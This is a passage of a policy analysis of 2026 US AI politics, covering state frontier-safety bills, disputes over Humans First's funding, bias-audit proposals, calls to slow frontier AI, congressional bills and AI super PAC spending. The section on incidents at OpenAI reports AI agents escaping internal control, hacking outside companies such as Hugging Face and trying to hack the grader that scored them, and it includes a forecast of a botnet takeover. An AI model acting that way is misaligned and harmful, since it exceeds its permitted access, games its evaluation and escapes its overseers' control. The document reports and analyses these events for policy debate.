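The bill would have been hard to criticize as "woke". Compact's *On AI, Trump Should Support Red States* pointed out that it did not "seek to encode a progressive outlook into AI models", and called Sacks's stated concern about woke ideology a canard.

Opponents could complain that the Utah bill would add to a patchwork of state rules, but this objection was weak. Fiefia had copied most of California's SB 53, and Utah's AI office could have set up an alternative way to comply if the federal government adopted equivalent or stricter reporting rules. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, which is sympathetic to the bill, noted that Sacks had praised New York's governor for bringing her state's bill closer to California's. A more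 likely reason for the opposition is that a Republican copy of SB 53 would have helped make California's rules a national standard before Congress agreed on one of its own.

The bill never reached a vote of the full House. The House struck its enacting clause on March 6, the last day of the session, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286*. Pressure from Washington probably mattered, since the committee had supported the bill without a dissenting vote two weeks before the letter. But some resistance to AI bills may have been local. A Utah bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68–1 but fell three votes short in the Senate. KSL expected a new version of Fiefia's bill to address the White House's "specific objections", but the letter had not specified any.

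Other Republicans defended Utah's right to act. In the week the session ended, 50 Republican state lawmakers told Trump that state efforts to reduce "risks at leading AI labs" were consistent with conservative principles, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

The White House was more specific that spring about a Missouri bill from State Senator Joe Nicola, a Republican. The bill would make the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes, which is much broader than a frontier safety rule. An official told Nicola that the bill was overly broad and that some penalties were "a bit steep" (Mitchell, 2026, *White House Pressures Lawmakers in Missouri, Tennessee on AI Safeguard Bills*). These were ordinary complaints about burden, again made without either label. Nicola disagreed but was working on an 11th version.

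### Humans First and the charge of a fake grassroots movement

Commentators used partisan labels that the White House had not used in its letter. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* called Utah's bill a "leftist" operation with roots in effective altruism and claimed that the bill's design served Anthropic's competitive interests.

The Dossier, a conservative publication, reported that Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice and one of SB 53's sponsors, gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 five days before he introduced his bill. It also reported that the Secure AI Project, another SB 53 sponsor, hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby for Fiefia's bill and commissioned favorable polling. The project's chief executive, according to the publication, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder tied to effective altruism. If these details are right, the same network promoted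 frontier rules in both California and Utah. They do not show that the donation led Fiefia to introduce the bill, because he had presumably been working on it for more than five days, and advocacy groups often give money to legislators who already agree with them.

The larger target was Humans First, which organized the May letter. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two people from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, incorporated the group in January 2026. It launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with separate coalitions for the left and the right. In April it became a conservative organization with Kremer as its chair.

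Sacks called Humans First "a censorship power play" in March, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleged at length that effective altruists had recruited conservatives to disguise a plan to control what AI systems may say.

The Dossier's article comes close to applying both labels to Humans First. Its headline refers to "AI Doomsayers", and its complaint about censorship resembles the complaint about "woke AI", because both allege that progressives decide what a chatbot may say. But The Dossier quoted no proposal by Humans First to regulate chatbots' opinions, and the group's May letter was about weapons, infrastructure and financial markets.

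The group's origins are better documented. The Center for AI Safety lent Humans First money to get started. Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan and would not say how much it was. The center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, between November 2022 and early 2024. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so the publication had little reason to exaggerate these links. Steinhauser said that people at the center had asked him who could lead the conservative side, and that he had recommended Kremer.

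Kremer replied that the group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Open Philanthropy, and that she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier. Her denial may be literally true, but his foundation had funded the organization that made the loan. She also said, "I am not for sale", and her long record of organizing for Trump makes it hard to see her as a tool of Democratic donors.

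Allen's history is stronger evidence that the members' views are their own. He had summed up his beliefs about AI as "Humans First" by May 2025, before he and the center discussed creating the group. He calls his allies in AI safety "doomers" and does not share their belief that AI will lead to collective ruin, though he thinks some of their warnings are useful. He left when the group split into left and right because he wanted it to stay nonpartisan. Even The Dossier acknowledged that Bannon's skepticism might be genuine, and wrote that the organizers had "harvested" such views rather than created them.

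The critics are right about who founded and first financed Humans First, and its supporters should know the size of the loan. But a donor can fund a group whose supporters already held its views.

### Support for other AI rules

Conservatives who are hostile to the AI industry do not necessarily support frontier safety rules. Many Republicans opposed the moratorium on state AI laws before the Senate's 99–1 vote, but their reasons varied. Paxton wanted to save a Texas law protecting children. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, objected that it violated states' rights. Neither reason implies that developers should test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons.

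Humans First has moved toward a different issue, data center construction. At a protest it co-hosted in New Jersey in July 2026, Transformer found Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties. None of the protesters it interviewed seemed to know much about the group beyond its name. People who oppose a nearby data center may have no opinion about frontier models.

Support for Utah's bill is ambiguous in the same way. Parents testified about chatbots that had harmed their children, and Utah Policy's headline, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, mentions children before the public. A legislator could have voted for the bill because of its child protection plan and cared little about its plan for catastrophes. The Hawley bill and the May letter are clearer evidence of support for frontier rules, because neither depends on a provision about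 children.

### Republican versions of a fairness rule

Texas Republicans have accepted a narrow fairness rule. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. An employer whose hiring tool falls below the four-fifths threshold for women has not broken the law unless someone can show that the employer meant to exclude them.

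Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who helped defeat the moratorium, went further in a 2026 draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act). One part would create a federal evaluation program for advanced AI with the same name as Hawley's. Developers could not release an advanced system until they had complied with the program's requirements, according to a summary by Blackburn's office.

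Another part of the draft, headed "Bias Mitigation and Equity", would require annual independent audits of every high-risk AI system. The heading resembles the language of Colorado's AI fairness rules, but the auditors would look for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Blackburn's office said the purpose was to combat a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures".

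| | Colorado's 2024 law | Texas's 2025 law | Blackburn's 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination covered | By race, sex, age, disability, religion and other protected traits | Against a protected class | By viewpoint or political affiliation |
| Unequal results without intent | Covered if unlawful | Not enough to prove a violation | Not specified |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care and assess the system each year | Do not intend to discriminate | Pay for a yearly outside audit and report the results to the FTC |

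Blackburn's audit would be stricter than Colorado's assessment because a company could not audit itself. It would also apply to providers of any size. But it would be weaker in that the audit section requires providers to report discrimination, not to correct it. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn described the evaluations as covering "protected characteristics, including political affiliation", which suggests that they also cover race and sex, although the draft's audit section mentions neither.

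Mike Davis, founder of the conservative Article III Project, welcomed the audits in Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill as a way to stop technology companies from silencing conservatives, in the group's *A3P Statement on the Introduction of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by the senator's office, quotes another supporter praising the bill for pushing back on "blue-state speech policing and bias mandates". These conservatives accept that the government can sometimes make companies test AI for bias, but they disagree with Colorado about whom the tests should protect.

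Blackburn's draft combines a frontier safety rule with a complaint about progressive bias, and that complaint leads her to propose more regulation. She is only one senator, however, and Hawley takes no position in his bill on either kind of bias audit.

The audits would also raise the problem that conservatives see in disparate impact. An auditor could test a chatbot with paired questions about politicians from each party, but a hiring tool is harder to check because employers rarely know how applicants vote. The auditor could submit matched applications that differ only in a sign of political affiliation, such as volunteer work for a campaign. If the auditor instead compared how many Republicans and Democrats the tool selected, an unequal result could count as discrimination without proof of intent. Employers would then have an incentive to balance their numbers by party, just as the Justice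 Department says they now have an incentive to balance them by race.

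## The September 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

Many of the conservatives who asked for frontier safety rules in the spring of 2026 distrusted the companies those rules would bind. In September the heads of several of these companies asked the government to help slow AI development. President Trump called the warnings part of a "SICK conspiracy". David Sacks told the companies to slow themselves down. Critics on the left wanted more regulation than the companies had proposed, but did not trust the companies to design it.

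### The incidents at OpenAI

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), Anthropic had found by March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack about as well as a national government. Amodei wrote in June that the model had proved AI to be a matter of "global and national strategic consequence", and that biological risks might soon follow.

Those warnings were about what people might do with a model, whereas the incidents at OpenAI involved models acting on their own. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that AI agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the incident had been much worse than the company had implied.

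In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributed the July attack on Hugging Face to a swarm of agents that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

Yudkowsky and colleagues campaign against superhuman AI, and Amodei competes with OpenAI, so both had a reason to describe the incident as alarming. But Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, and acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

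His forecast is more speculative. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This assumes that models become more capable while misbehaving about as badly as before. Developers could avert that outcome by fixing the misbehavior, and he says he wants the extra time for that work.

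### Voluntary tests and the FRONTIER Act

In May, the White House indefinitely postponed a planned executive order on AI after Sacks and others intervened, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #170*. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that Trump had since signed an order creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them.

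Senior officials also reportedly discussed having the government acquire stakes in major AI companies, and Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI could give up some shares voluntarily. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from the models it was evaluating, which would create a different risk of regulatory capture from the one Sacks has warned about.

The Illinois legislature went further than the White House by passing SB 315, which Mowshowitz described as a variation on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with one important addition, a third-party audit.

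In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were trying to replace such state laws with a federal rule. Transformer called their June draft the best AI bill yet but doubted that it would get far. The FRONTIER Act, which they now sponsor, would prevent other states from copying Illinois's audit requirement. A strong supporter of frontier safety rules could therefore oppose the bill if its federal duties are weaker than the state duties they replace.

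### The calls to slow down

Congress was still on its summer break when Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that the warning had jolted some lawmakers. The warning was evidence of what people inside the laboratories think, but not that they are right. Having just quit, however, Coxon had less to gain from a favorable rule than the company did.

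OpenAI had also changed its tone. In May 2025 Altman had asked senators for regulation that "does not slow us down". On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted to work with Congress on national safety regulation, and that Congress should act before adjourning.

Amodei published his essay on September 12. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful ones might go wrong. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

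He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had, not that they should stop training models. Each frontier company would first give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so they could inspect the training process as well as the finished model. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to providing this access, and he asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

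Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. So did many people who work on AI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress.

### "Conspiracy", "hoax" and "globalists"

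Trump responded in Ireland the day after Amodei's essay appeared, blaming "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Basu, *Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026). The next day he wrote on Truth Social of a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (The New Daily, 2026). TechSpot (2026) reported that he also called the safety concerns a "hoax". On September 21 he said that robots would not be attacking people any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026).

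Trump's speech to the United Nations on September 22 added the label "globalist". Ward Clark (2026), writing for the conservative site RedState, summarized it as a promise that "globalists" would never control "super intelligence", the name Trump now prefers for AI. "Globalist" is an old insult for people who want international institutions to limit American power. The label fits the last of Amodei's steps, on international coordination, but not outside evaluators at an American company or a law passed by Congress.

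Trump wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". It does have some, as Anthropic had learned in its dispute with the Pentagon. But hacking laws generally punish people who intend to break into a computer, and at Hugging Face the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Criminal law also mostly applies after harm is done, whereas Amodei wanted evaluators to find the problem first.

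None of these replies used the word "woke." Trump had called Anthropic a "WOKE COMPANY" in February, which made it an obvious target for an opponent who wanted to connect frontier safety with "woke AI." But in his September remarks he accused the people giving the warnings of inventing a danger, not of promoting an ideology. Amodei's three steps do not mention discrimination, and neither do the proposals in Congress that Basu lists, which range from a testing requirement to a ban.

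Trump's allies did not all share his certainty. Vice President JD Vance expressed caution about regulation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). But Mike Rogers, an ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" until government could catch up.

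### Could the companies slow down alone?

Sacks argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic believe frontier AI is moving too fast, they can slow down without using the federal government to make their competitors do the same. Johnson repeated the argument on television.

This is a fair test of sincerity, since anyone can ask for a rule that will probably never pass. But it has a weakness as a policy, which an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose four companies are on course to build a model that could cause a catastrophe. Three are American and would finish in 12, 14 and 16 months. The fourth is Chinese and would finish in 17.

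| Who waits six months | When the first such model appears | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | The American leader |
| The American leader only | Month 14 | The second American company |
| All three American companies | Month 17 | The Chinese company |
| All four companies | Month 18 | The American leader |

If the leading company follows Sacks's advice, it delays the danger by two months and falls from first place to last. Companies in that position have reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone, even if they are sincere.

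The example also supports an objection to Amodei's claim that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. This is true only if the delay is shorter than the lead or China slows down as well. If all the American companies waited six months, China would take the lead, which is the outcome Sacks and Trump fear most. With a four-month wait, the American leader would finish in month 16, still ahead of China.

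The evidence on China is mixed. jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", the kind of development that alarmed Amodei.

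Anthropic has since done a little of what Sacks suggested. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. This is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But a company with a comfortable lead risks little by waiting six weeks, since the leader in the example could do so and still finish first.

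### Who would capture whom

Basu reported that Trump's allies in venture capital regard the safety alarms as a cynical attempt by the dominant companies to lock in favorable rules. When this accusation was made against SB 53, it was mainly about paperwork, and the law's exemptions addressed most of it. A limit on the pace of progress, by contrast, restrains competition directly. If every top company slows down, the one that is ahead can keep its lead without having to outspend the others.

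Anthropic had a strong commercial position to protect. Karpf pointed out that it was winning the AI race and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. It was also boasting of a $30 trillion addressable market, the total revenue its products could in theory compete for. Amodei's request that governments make other companies accept outside evaluators fits the suspicion that Anthropic was protecting this position, since it had already agreed to accept them itself.

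Altman and Musk would have little reason to welcome a plan that helped Anthropic at their expense, so their support makes that version of the accusation less likely. But rivals can all profit from an agreement to compete less, as in a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

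A cartel, however, usually tries to keep newcomers out. The limits Amodei describes would apply to companies at the frontier, so a challenger could keep catching up until it reached the frontier too. That would erode the leaders' advantage, unless the final rules also made it harder to enter the industry. He also wants outsiders to verify that companies comply, including his own, whereas a company only pretending to slow down would probably prefer that nobody check. His plan therefore offers the leading companies some protection from one another but not much from newcomers, and the details of any actual limit would matter more than his motives.

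Karpf, writing in Tech Policy Press, was as suspicious of Amodei as Sacks was, but for nearly the opposite reason. He agreed "absolutely" that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He thought the right response to Amodei's essay was to stop entrusting him with so much power. He argued that a handful of unrestrained companies competing for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that regulation can change what the market rewards.

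Sacks and Karpf both worry that a few companies will control the rules. Sacks expects this to happen when the government passes a law that those companies asked for, while Karpf expects it when the government leaves the decisions to them. Telling the companies to slow themselves down solves the problem as Sacks sees it, but Karpf objects to this approach because it would let Amodei and Altman decide how much risk everyone else must accept.

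Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and threaten violators with up to 20 years in prison. Companies would have less to gain from influencing these rules, because there would be no licenses to win. But a pause would leave today's leading companies with the strongest models anyone had built. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

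### The bills in Congress

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a much narrower bill. Thune is the Republican majority leader, and Klobuchar is a Democrat from Minnesota. According to Basu, their plan would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Sources told Gold that it was the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027.

Cruz's involvement is the most surprising. In July 2024 he dismissed the dangers as "all theoretical". In September 2026 he wrote that he was working on legislation to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". He could consistently support this bill and still reject any rule on disparate impact, because he attacked the two kinds of rule on separate grounds in 2024.

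Thune, a Republican with the power to schedule a vote, answered Trump directly, arguing that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming America's position in the AI race. Thune spoke with Klobuchar about a "path forward" on the night Amodei published his essay.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to offer a measure requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems. California's SB 1047 had included a similar requirement. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would punish entrepreneurs. He now wanted the government to certify new models, and he proposed a new federal agency and criminal penalties for companies.

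| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Must they wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's June draft | Address and disclose catastrophic risks | No |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's plan | Test for catastrophic risks and report them | No, as Basu described it |
| Kennedy's measure | Be able to shut their systems down | No |
| Khanna's plan | Have new models certified | Yes |
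| Sanders and Casar's proposal | Stop developing advanced AI | Nobody could approve superintelligence |

Sacks's warning about a "DMV for AI" applies to Khanna's plan but not to the one Cruz and Thune were negotiating, which resembles SB 53 more than a licensing system. That plan would still be a frontier safety rule, and Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, was helping to write it.

Party lines were less clear than Trump's posts suggested. Sanders and Steve Bannon were due to speak at the same AI conference in Washington on September 15, and the Republican Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Democrats broadly agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Some wanted new institutions before new rules. Ruben Gallego of Arizona, for example, asked for a Senate committee on AI with subpoena power.

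None of these proposals had become law by early December. Trump's opposition was one obstacle, but Congress has also failed to pass measures with far less powerful opponents. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, doubted that Congress would "get AI done" when it had not even passed a budget.

### Trump's position since September

Trump has become somewhat more willing to discuss risk, though not to accept a binding rule. Later in September, he and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel and described it as a hotline for reporting incidents.

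On September 29 Trump met technology executives at the White House, among them Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson, who had asked for such a summit, promised "steady hands" afterward but no legislation. The administration also produced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, advocated industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. If so, the White House endorsed part of his plan in the same season that Trump called the warnings behind it a conspiracy.

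The same mixture appeared in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. On November 19 Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to cooperate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", according to jacquesthibs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

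These statements are compatible if Trump objects to international institutions but not to a bargain between two governments. They are harder to reconcile with his claim in September that a smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, so it is unclear what either country has agreed to do, but neither the statements nor the record creates a duty for American developers.

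In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. His proposal goes well beyond the plan that Thune and Cruz were discussing. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

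## AI super PACs in the 2026 elections

The 2026 midterms, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January, were the first in which AI executives and investors spent heavily. They spent mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs put $79 million into 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

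The super PACs' ads are useful evidence of whether labels such as "woke AI" and "doomer" win votes, because consultants pay for every second of airtime and have reason to drop phrases that don't persuade voters. In the most expensive AI race of the year, the ads that reporters quoted used neither label.

### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that began in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers", and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. A newer arm, Building the Future, promotes data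 centers.

Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, and that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected.

The rival network centers on Public First Action, a nonprofit that may take part in elections as long as politics is not its primary activity. Its allied super PACs include Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) listed the group's priorities, including more public visibility into AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and no preemption of state laws without a strong federal standard. Discrimination is not one of its stated priorities. At the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million,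 according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

The industry's side spent less than its opponents. Gage counts $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that trackers call "pro-safety". Some of the $44.4 million came from newer groups, such as Guardrails Alliance, that care more about who controls AI than about catastrophic risks.

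### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When it announced the first donation, Anthropic (2026) denied that the policies it supported were "for the benefit of Anthropic as an AI developer". It added that transparency rules should cover only companies developing the most powerful models.

Many news organizations assumed the February gift was campaign money. Reuters reported that Anthropic would spend it to back candidates, though the company had written about public education and policy. Transformer later revealed in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the money to influence federal elections. The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government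 contractors. Until then Anthropic had not corrected the mistake, which probably made the group look more formidable than it was. In July, Anthropic (2026) published the restriction and said it also covered state and local elections.

A restricted gift can still help a group campaign. Nonprofits of this type usually keep political activity below half of their spending. Suppose that Public First Action itself had raised $100 million by late July, which is roughly its June total plus Anthropic's second gift. It could then spend almost $50 million on elections. Without Anthropic's $40 million, it could spend almost $30 million. The gifts would therefore raise its legal limit by about $20 million, even if none of that money paid for campaign ads. The group seems to have stayed well below any such limit. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate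 super PAC* that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC. That gift has no restriction on campaign use.

Critics saw the donations as an attempt at regulatory capture. Earle (2026) reported in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers suspected a "disguised power grab" meant to shut out competitors. He quoted James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Earle also called Public First Action a super PAC, which made the donations look more like campaign money than they were.

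The donations show that Anthropic wanted regulation enough to pay for it, but who would bear the burden depends on the rules it wants. In February it emphasized disclosure rules that would exempt smaller developers, and the charge of regulatory capture is weak against those. By July it was writing that transparency was not enough and that governments should ultimately be able to "slow or block" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That power is much closer to licensing, and rivals would have more to fear from it. The donors on the other side invest in AI companies, so they have a commercial interest too.

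### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who once worked for the data company Palantir. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's frontier safety rule. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and to report dangerous incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like California's SB 53, it places no duties on employers or lenders that use AI.

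In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat of Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. By February Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First Action's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal filings that the two networks spent a total of $21.3 million on Bores, or 42% of their spending on primaries.

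Groups spent more supporting Alex Bores than opposing him. Stan puts the spending at about $15 million for him and more than $8.1 million against him. Other counts of the support range from about $11 million, in West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*, to $19.26 million, in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, probably because they include different allied groups.

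At least one early attack ad did mention AI law. It called state rules like the RAISE Act a "chaotic patchwork", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Trump and Republicans in Congress had made the same complaint about state AI laws in general.

By June the attack had become personal. Fortune (2026) reported that during a televised debate, Think Big ran an ad claiming that Bores was "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told The Verge Today that he had Anthropic in mind. Voters heard that a company owned the candidate. This was a version of the regulatory capture charge without the economic argument that his law would burden startups, which would have been hard to make about a law aimed at the largest developers.

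Bores's supporters responded similarly. In one of their ads, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors". Each side was telling Democrats that rich outsiders were backing the other. The pro-Bores ad also gave Democrats a party cue by associating opposition to AI regulation with Trump.

"Woke" would have been a strange insult in a Manhattan Democratic primary. Calling Bores a "doomer" might have reminded voters who already wanted regulation that he took the danger seriously. The absence of both words is therefore weak evidence about how either would work on Republicans.

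Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, 35.0% to 39.1%. Lasher was Nadler's chosen successor, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and Hashim and Irwin note that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so his win is unlikely to reflect voter opposition to frontier safety rules.

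The attacks may have helped Bores. He was little known before the industry targeted him, and voters learned about him from the publicity about its spending. Leicht concluded in *The Flood* that nobody has a very compelling account of what happened in the race.

### Republican candidates

Both networks also backed Republicans. In February, Public First Action was advertising for Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, and Defending Our Values was advertising for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, as Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Both states' primaries were still months away. Digital Journal reported that Leading the Future was preparing to spend millions on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida while the state's Republicans fought over AI legislation.

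The networks' choice of candidates is clearer than what these ads told Republican voters. Blackburn had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, and she also wants audits of political bias in AI. A network devoted to AI safeguards was willing to support her, which it would not have been if AI safeguards and criticism of progressive bias belonged to opposite political camps.

Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, even though he had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. A network may support a safe incumbent to gain his goodwill, whatever he thinks of AI, so its support for a candidate is an imperfect guide to what it wants from Congress.

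Supporters of regulation made the clearest attempt to combine the two kinds of rule in advertising, though their ads concerned a bill rather than an election. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran ads against Representative Lori Trahan because the June draft she wrote with Jay Obernolte would preempt state laws. Leicht, who liked the draft, wrote that the campaign ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. Opponents of preemption include civil rights groups, unions and parents, so the group had a practical reason to mention several kinds of harm together. But the ads encouraged viewers to think of state AI laws as a single package, as supporters of a moratorium also do.

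### The November results

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was the $4.8 million its affiliates spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts this as the network's only competitive race. Gage also counts House races in Montana and North Carolina, and the network lost all three.

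Public First had more success with Democrats than with Republicans. Gage lists four Democrats it supported who won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53. Of the five Republicans she lists, only Ricketts won. Hashim's statement that safety PACs "won big" is true mainly of their Democrats. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, but the winner was Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by the industry's network, Leading the Future.

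| Race | Party | Message | Label used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, ads against Bores | Democratic primary | State rules are a "chaotic patchwork"; Bores is "bought and sold" | "Patchwork", then a simplified charge of capture | Bores lost |
| New York's 12th district, ads for Bores | Democratic primary | "Trump's megadonors" want to destroy him | None | Bores lost |
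| Nebraska Senate, ads for Ricketts | Republican | Support for the senator | None known | Ricketts won |
| South Carolina Senate, spending for Graham | Republican | Support for the candidate | None known | Graham lost |
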